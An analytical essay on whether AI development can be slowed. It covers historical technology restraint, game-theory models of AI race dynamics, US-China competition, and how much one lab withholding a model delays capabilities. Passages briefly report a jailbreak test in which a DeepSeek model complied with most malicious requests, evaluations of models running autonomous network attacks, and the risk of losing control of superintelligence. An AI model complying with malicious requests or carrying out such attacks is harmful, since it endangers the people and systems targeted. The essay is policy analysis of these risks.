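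Test bans worked best where states could detect violations. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where an explosion is hard to hide, but they kept testing underground. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet in the 25 years after 1998 only North Korea announced a test.

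### Racing against rivals who had dropped out

AI leaders often argue that they must continue because China will. During the Second World War and the Cold War, American scientists made similar arguments about Germany and the Soviet Union, and Belfield thinks they were mistaken both times.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. But after German scientists split the atom, he feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of the country's economic output.

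In June 1942, before the Americans had achieved their first chain reaction, Germany decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country was short of workers and materials. The Americans did not know this. By late 1944, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had good reason to believe that there would be no German bomb. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, left, but nearly everyone else stayed. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project had lost its original purpose of countering a German bomb, but it had money, staff and momentum, and the United States was still at war with Japan. The Americans tested a bomb in July and destroyed two Japanese cities in August.

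Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, because no government would easily have spent so much in peacetime and the Soviet Union relied on stolen American secrets to catch up by 1949. The historian Philip Zelikow, whom Lovely quotes, is not sure that anyone would have built an atomic bomb without the project. That seems too strong, and a delay of some years is easier to believe, because physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939 and both superpowers would have had reasons to build a bomb during the Cold War.

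*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) concludes that the scientists "were surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew at the time about the German programme. Even a small chance of a Nazi monopoly could justify a very large effort, but not the failure to keep checking whether the danger was still there.

The "missile gap" began with a bad estimate. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. That November, the Gaither Report, an official American study, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred of these missiles by 1961 at the latest. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like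 sausages".

In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had spent years working on how to survive the Soviet lead, and discovered that it had never existed. Belfield estimates that fear of this lead brought forward the build-up of long-range missiles by around five years.

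Intelligence can also underestimate a rival. American experts thought the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took them four years. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after the missile gap, American forecasts tended to underestimate future Soviet forces. So governments should spend a lot on finding out whether a rival has dropped out of a race, rather than assume that it has.

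The companies at the frontier of AI are plainly racing one another, and they sell models that anyone can test. China's intentions are harder to judge. AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin, warns that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and frighten others into copying them. Nobody can tell from past Chinese models whether China would carry on if American companies stopped.

### Products that people wanted to sell

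The British, French and American governments all backed supersonic airliners. The US Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, partly because of its cost and partly because of protests over noise and pollution. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom. Concorde, the British and French model, carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them, mostly across the Atlantic. In June 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban. The ban was only one reason supersonic jets stayed rare, since Concorde burned so much fuel that few airlines wanted it anyway. But the ban further weakened the business and gave manufacturers little reason to improve on Concorde.

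Governments also phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable product in wide use, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. CFCs were used in refrigerators and sprays, and scientists had found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers could sell replacement chemicals instead, which made the phase-out easier to accept. The ban largely worked, despite some illegal trade.

Encryption software is a closer but less encouraging comparison for AI. Until 1996 the United States applied weapons export controls to strong encryption, which held back its use by private companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites these rules as a precedent for restricting AI research. But in 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. The controls could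 slow companies that wanted to sell encryption legally, but could do little to stop people from copying a free program.

### How far the record carries over to AI

The lists of restrained technologies have the same selection effect as Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions. For every weapon that governments abandoned, there may be ten that they built as soon as they could. Maas points to a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop, but a machine that nobody built leaves few traces, and those who hear of it tend to assume that it would never have worked. Nobody has properly counted both kinds of case, so the record cannot be used to estimate the probability that the world would restrain AI. It does contain enough clear examples to show that useful technologies are not always built as soon as possible.

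Differences in economic value matter more. Cloned babies had almost no market, and supersonic jets had a small one. AI companies earn money from each model while they work on the next. Maas lists this among the reasons to expect less restraint with AI, since projects are easier to abandon when they take a long time, have an uncertain payoff and produce nothing useful along the way. Lovely replies that the economy does not yet depend on powerful AI as it depends on fossil fuels, and that governments could limit future systems while leaving existing ones in use. A slowdown of that kind would hurt customers much less, but it would do less to protect investors who are betting on the future systems.

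Experts disagree about how easily AI development could be hidden. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs) that "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor", because the data, algorithms and talent are spread around the world. He notes that China made its own advanced chips after the United States restricted exports. Lovely counters that training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers.

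The comparisons with nuclear power and PGP, the encryption software, each fit part of the problem. A giant data center is at least as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, but a finished model is a file that can be copied, as PGP was. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore describes a plan to gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites and restrict research that could make the monitoring useless.

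Governments can stop one company's product, but the same capability may still be available elsewhere. According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems.

Nearly all of these cases are delays, and some may yet end. Grace criticises a habit of assuming that people gain no time at all unless they can stall AI forever. Lovely accepts that humanity may build powerful AI eventually, but argues that it matters a great deal whether this takes five, 20 or 100 years. The record supports them against Amodei's claim that even slowing AI substantially is untenable, at least if he means it as a general truth about valuable technology.

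Whether AI could be slowed depends on how far the conditions that made restraint possible for other technologies also hold for AI. The table lists the main ones. They come mostly from cases where restraint succeeded, which are not enough to establish which conditions are essential. The marks for AI are judgements.

| Condition | Where it helped | Did AI meet it in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Little profit along the way | Human cloning, exotic weapons | No. Companies sell each generation of models. |
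| An acceptable substitute | CFCs, embryo editing, stem cells from cloned embryos | Partly. Existing AI meets many needs, but gives no lead over rivals. |
| Strong public or professional aversion | Cloning, embryo editing | Partly. Most Americans in the few polls on superhuman AI opposed it, but the companies building it can still recruit and sell. |
| Few people or institutions to persuade | Recombinant DNA, cancelled military projects | Partly. There are few frontier developers, but they compete and answer to different governments. |
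| A scarce physical input | Nuclear weapons | Yes for training frontier models, no for copying them. |
| Violations that others can see | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Partly. Large data centers are visible, but algorithms and small training runs are not. |
| Enforceable rules | Embryo editing, supersonic flight over land | Partly. Governments can stop companies at home, but no treaty limits how capable AI may become. |
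| Little fear of falling behind a rival | US biological weapons, countries under American nuclear protection | No. The United States and China each fear the other's lead. |

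## How competition pushes developers to move faster

Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to move faster, or to spend less on safety, than they would if their rivals held back. A company may wish that everyone would take longer but still hurry because it expects its rivals to hurry, and they expect the same of it.

### Companies that sped up

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-known example. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022, and The New York Times later reported that OpenAI executives had rushed it out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Google had demonstrated its own conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not released it to the general public. In December 2022, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers would hurt its reputation more.

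Google soon became less cautious. Its management declared a "code red", and according to The New York Times an internal presentation proposed a "green lane" for approving AI products faster and said the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it took. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." An advertisement for Bard contained an error about the James Webb telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

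That April, Bloomberg reported that an employee who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. The manager replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch. Bard did no great damage. But Google had both the technology and a reason to hold it back before ChatGPT appeared, and neither changed much in the next ten weeks, when the main difference was that a rival had launched first.

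Later cases involve safety testing. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the safety team had about a week for its tests and that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from several months for earlier ones. People familiar with the tests told the newspaper that competition was the reason. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

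OpenAI may be right about that, and shorter tests are not always worse. But automated tests mostly look for problems people have already thought of. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

In late 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 did better than OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a "code red" of his own and put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. One of its executives said the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. That is plausible, since training a new model from scratch takes longer than that. Competition can more easily change how a company uses its staff and when it decides a model is ready than how quickly it can do research.

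Companies do not always give in to this pressure. In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. It released the model only to selected partners, who used it to repair their own software.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition can lead careful people to take large risks. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, regardless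 of the other teams' safety levels.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. Each team chooses the safety level at which the gain equals the loss, *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if the formula gives more than 1.

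With two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the safety level drops to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. But two teams that each mind losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5) take every precaution. A higher *μ* also makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety helps a team less.

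The teams behave differently if they all know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to be less careful by more than *Δ*, for an expected payoff of just under *s* − *Δ*. If it let the leader win, it could expect *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore lowers its safety to *Δ*/*e*, the point at which the second team no longer gains by overtaking it. This makes the closest races the most dangerous. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a leader that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1.

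The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give for *μ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams occasionally makes the race safer, though more enmity between them never does. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With *μ* = 5 and enmity *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

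More information usually makes the race more dangerous in this model, but that may not be true of real races. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover they are close. Overall, public information was safer than private information, except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. Armstrong and his co-authors assume the most decisive race possible, since the highest score always wins. A mistaken belief can be worse than either public or private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety, as the United States arguably did during the missile gap.

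Better safety technology might help less than one would hope. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes "risk compensation", in which making a dangerous technology safer encourages competitors to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. In some cases the extra risk-taking cancels the whole safety benefit.

Racing to the Precipice assumes that somebody will build AI. Its teams choose only how carefully to build it, and the paper calculates how bad the result might be. It therefore can't support the idea that nobody can stop a race, though it is sometimes taken that way. It also leaves out regulators and customers, who may punish a company for a careless product. It does show that sensible people who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

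### How the belief in a race can start one

Racing to the Precipice leaves out the choice of whether to race. In a simpler game that includes it, two developers each decide whether to race or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. These are the payoffs to one developer; the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain** | 4 | 0 |
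| **You race** | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both restrain. But restraint is risky, because a developer who restrains alone gets nothing. If *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain, then restraint yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only when *p* is above 2/3.

If two developers each think there is a 60% chance that the other will show restraint, each expects a payoff of 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so both race and get 2. If each puts the chance at 70%, the expected payoff is 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing, so both show restraint and get 4. Only their beliefs differ between the two cases, and in both the outcome seems to confirm them. Two developers who raced because they thought a race was inevitable can each cite the other's racing as evidence, although neither would have raced if it had trusted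 the other slightly more.

Even if developers are already racing, the race may have been avoidable. Public statements can also affect whether companies race. When the head of a company says that nobody can slow AI down, rivals learn something about what that company is likely to do. If they then put the chance that it will hold back at 60% instead of 70%, that is enough to make them race.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. Even a developer that was certain its rival would restrain itself would do better by racing, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. The developers need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine of 2 for racing alone, which would bring that payoff back down to 3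 and make trust useful again.

Suppose mutual racing in the original table is worth 1 instead of 2, perhaps because it is more likely to end in disaster. Racing is then worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, and restraint is the better choice when *p* is above 1/2. If both developers come to see a race as more dangerous, they need less trust to avoid one.

Trust is harder with more competitors. Amodei spoke of six leading companies, so each has five rivals. Suppose one company racing is enough to spoil restraint for the others. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which is below the 2/3 needed in the original game. To reach 2/3, each rival would have to be about 92% likely to hold back.

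### Which game are AI developers playing?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, gives a general version of these calculations. Cooperation here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else. A company should cooperate if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the probability that its rival cooperates, *a* is the company's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. Cooperation becomes easier if companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less when only their rival defects, gain less from defecting alone, or suffer more when everybody defects.

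In many industries, companies benefit from being first to market without racing to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues gave pharmaceuticals as an example and thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complicated model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

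This suggests that companies are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than society as a whole is. If everyone races and the result is a disaster, the public suffers most of the harm, so the payoff from mutual racing looks better to a company than it should. The payoff from racing alone can also be large. Epoch AI's price data show that a developer can charge the most just after it reaches a new level of performance. The leader of an AI company who thinks a disaster would kill everyone has a personal reason to see the payoffs differently, but shares decisions with investors and employees who may disagree.

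On the other hand, AI companies release new models every few months, so a company that cuts corners today may find its rivals less cooperative next time. Askell and her co-authors point out that cooperation is generally easier in repeated games for this reason. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage, since later companies can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research. This would change if one company could get too far ahead for others to catch up. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, might make that possible, and companies that expect it have less reason to care about their reputation in later rounds.

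In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments are in a trust dilemma, like the game with the 2/3 threshold, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are right, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead. Its rivals might attack its data centers before it finishes building the system. It might lose control of a system stronger than any army. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

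In the illustrative payoffs, each government gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice whenever *p*, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 1/9, so a government should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will. These numbers are not estimates, and the argument depends on how much better mutual restraint really is than a race.

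Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a well-informed government would race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races because the risk is lower. If it thought China was only 5% likely to go ahead, it would not race. The risk of losing control is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the United States believes about China.

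This argument works well against people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage, because losing control of a technology that powerful would be terrible. It works less well against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage and a small risk of disaster, since that person may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to find out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two countries either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends mainly on how close the countries are, how much the winner gains and how bad a catastrophe would be. They found four possibilities:

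- Both countries pause because they fear a catastrophe more than they fear losing.
- Both race because they fear losing more. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other, but race if they don't.
- The leader pauses and the country behind it races, hoping to overtake.

With a 15% risk of catastrophe, even a country that was sure to win would expect more harm than benefit from racing if a catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good (0.85 ÷ 0.15). Anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction will probably put the ratio much higher. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for a pause, but they cite polls and expert statements as signs that people are taking the danger more seriously. Their model, though, depends on how governments see the danger, and a government can ignore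 both.

### Are the United States and China in a race?

In the United States, many politicians and business leaders take it for granted that they are in an AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

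Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more careful case for staying ahead of China. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor and repress people, and that powerful AI could let it do so with fewer human enforcers. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States and its allies could extend this lead to 12–24 months by stopping chip smuggling, blocking Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centers, and preventing "distillation attacks". In these attacks, Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

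Anthropic also argues that safety would suffer if Chinese developers were level with American ones or close behind. It expects that companies in both countries would then feel more pressure to release models without proper testing, and that governments would be more reluctant to regulate them. As evidence that Chinese developers are less careful, it notes that only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In an American government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

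Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports part of this, since a leader can be more careful when its lead is larger. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, and its evidence about how safe Chinese models are does not show that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's focus on long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race in advertisements, industry papers and hearings before Congress. The investor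 Marc Andreessen, for example, used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against AI safety regulation.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence fits this view. It describes a Chinese policy called "AI+" that prioritizes using AI across the economy and the state, which a government could want without wanting superintelligence. It also reports that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Some in China are therefore racing, but there is much better evidence that Chinese companies want to catch up than that the Chinese state has decided to build superintelligence first.

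If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American policy could create the rival that American leaders fear. When those leaders promise to win, the Chinese government has less reason to expect restraint from them, and in the trust game that can be enough to make it race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar concern among experts who contributed to a collection of essays published at Cambridge. They worry less about whether the phrase "arms race" is accurate than about its becoming self-fulfilling. But China would want strong AI for economic and military reasons whatever Americans said about it, and it has reason to judge them by their chip controls as well as their speeches.

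Critics also question whether anyone can win. A Lawfare article argues that AI competition has no finish line and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they can quickly copy, distil or reverse-engineer AI. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line and calls the competition an "ongoing contest". It also agrees about the copying, and says Chinese developers have stayed close partly by using American chips and models. Anthropic and the article disagree over whether the United States can stop this. If it can, racing ahead produces a lead; otherwise, it speeds up Chinese developers too.

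Even a real lead might not make the world safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a country far behind, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a hostile country that is behind but can still win will cut corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A two-year American lead might discourage China from taking such risks, while a six-month lead might not, particularly if China believed that the United States would use superintelligence against it.

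Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that China might attack American data centers if it could not keep up. But Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, and think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change, though, if one side's AI were plainly improving itself very fast.

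A lead over China would also leave the competition between American companies in place. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that rivalry with China largely explains why the United States has not regulated that competition, and that controlling it requires an agreement between the two countries, according to The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026). He may be right about the politics, but Google hurried to release Bard because of OpenAI and Microsoft, and OpenAI declared its "code red" because of Google. Anthropic hopes for a future in which a few companies, all American, lead the world. If those companies are only a few months apart, each will still have a close rival, however far behind China is.

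## What changes if one company stops or holds back

A company that thinks AI is moving too fast can hold back in at least three ways. It can stop developing frontier models, keep developing them but withhold a finished model from most customers, or sell its models but refuse particular customers or uses. "Others would continue" is a possible reply in each case, but it depends on a different assumption about the others. To make up for the company's absence, rivals have to do the missing research if it stops development, have a model about as good if it withholds one, and only sell what they already have if it refuses a customer or use.

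### How long a withdrawal would delay powerful AI

Suppose that six equally good developers work independently on powerful AI and that each succeeds at a rate of 1/12 a year, so that any one alone would take 12 years on average. Together they have a rate of 6/12 a year, and the expected wait for the first success is 2 years. If one withdraws, the rate falls to 5/12 and the expected wait rises to 2.4 years, a delay of about five months.

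That average combines two outcomes. Five times out of six, another developer would have been first anyway, so the withdrawal makes no difference. One time in six, the company that withdrew would have been first, and its withdrawal delays powerful AI by an average of 2.4 years.

The wait grows more if a leading company withdraws. If one company supplies half the total rate (0.25 of the 0.5 a year), its withdrawal doubles the expected wait to 4.0 years. In general, if a company supplies a share *s* of the total rate, its withdrawal multiplies the wait by 1/(1 − *s*). When Amodei writes that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, he is in effect claiming that *s* is small for every company, including his own. A chief executive who tells investors that the company is far ahead of its rivals can't consistently make the same claim.

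Real developers are not independent, though. When a company closes, its researchers, investors and chips are still there. If they all moved to the five rivals and were just as productive, the total rate would return to 0.5 a year and the closure would cause no delay. On the other hand, rivals learn from a company's products and published research. If losing these slowed each rival by a fifth, their combined rate would drop to 1/3 a year and the expected wait would be 3.0 years.

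| What happens | Total rate afterwards | Expected wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of six equal developers withdraws | 0.42 a year | 2.4 years | 5 months |
| The same, and half its capacity moves to rivals | 0.46 a year | 2.2 years | 2 months |
| The same, and all its capacity moves to rivals | 0.50 a year | 2.0 years | None |
| One withdraws, and the rest become a fifth slower without it | 0.33 a year | 3.0 years | 1 year |
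| A leader with half the total rate withdraws | 0.25 a year | 4.0 years | 2 years |

A withdrawal could also slow the remaining companies by making them less afraid of losing. Google, for example, might have held back its chatbot longer if OpenAI had not released one.

The largest error probably comes from treating the developers' successes as independent. In the model with six equal developers, the second success comes 2.4 years after the first on average. Real developers use similar chips and methods, and often the same published research, so they tend to reach a given level at around the same time. If they would all have built powerful AI within three months of each other, removing the first would delay it by at most three months, whatever the expected wait had been. The lags between existing AI models are therefore a better guide to the delay than the assumed rates.

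### How quickly rivals catch up

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 23 days later on 11 December, scored 153.7. Both scores have an uncertainty range of roughly 151 to 161, so the two models were indistinguishable. OpenAI must have been close to this level when Google released its model. Without Google, the public would have waited about three more weeks for a model this capable, or somewhat longer if Google's release led OpenAI to release GPT-5.2 early.

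Removing Anthropic's public models from the same list of scores would not have lowered the top score at any time from November 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 4.7 in April, and none of them had the highest score on the day it came out. Opus 4.6 came closest, with 155.3, but OpenAI released a model that scored 155.9 on the same day. The ranges around these scores overlap, so a Claude model may have been the best at some point, and Claude may have been better at particular kinds of work. Meta, which people rarely count among the leaders, reached 155.1 on 8 April, two months after Anthropic and OpenAI reached similar scores.

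Companies with less compute are further behind. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the lag at three months.

Other measures give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably more reliable. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published its own results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable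 5 on 12 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Government testers found it much further behind at hacking.

All these lags are for followers with a leader to imitate. *America First*, a newsletter article written soon after Kimi K3 came out, suggests that if Chinese companies make progress largely by training on the answers of public American models, the United States could slow both countries' progress by slowing its own, without a treaty. The article concedes that this is speculation, since nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones. It also notes that Chinese teams invented several techniques that American companies now use.

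The argument is stronger for a whole country than for one company, because imitators who lost access to Claude could still copy ChatGPT or Gemini. They would lose much more if the company that withdrew were the only one with a particular ability. Anthropic thought it was roughly in that position when it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### Withholding a model: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It warned that the model could power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defences, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first partners. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*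 (2026) says that companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers had priority. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

By doing this, Anthropic was trying to control who could use the model in the meantime. It was not slowing its research. It had built the model, could keep using it, and had told its rivals that such a model was possible.

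Sixteen days later, on 23 April, OpenAI began selling access to a comparable model, GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had completed before. On AISI's six longest single tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, the two models did almost equally well. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six, and so did GPT-5.5 after AISI lifted a limit on how much text it could process.

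OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement 16 days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had independently built models of nearly the same ability, much as several inventors electrified the railroad. Anthropic could not change that by withholding its model. If Anthropic had never built it, customers could still have bought a slightly weaker model in April.

But a model that a company sells through its own servers is not available for every purpose. AISI tests models with their safeguards off, while the public versions of American models have safeguards meant to block attacks. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. So for many attackers, the important date is when an open-weight model becomes capable enough for their attacks.

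Open-weight models were slower to catch up. In June the strongest one for hacking was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that it performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so it still fell short of Mythos Preview. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. They also gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages. It never gained full control of the target, while the best models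 did so with 20 of the vulnerabilities on average. By then four closed models on public sale had also completed The Last Ones. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

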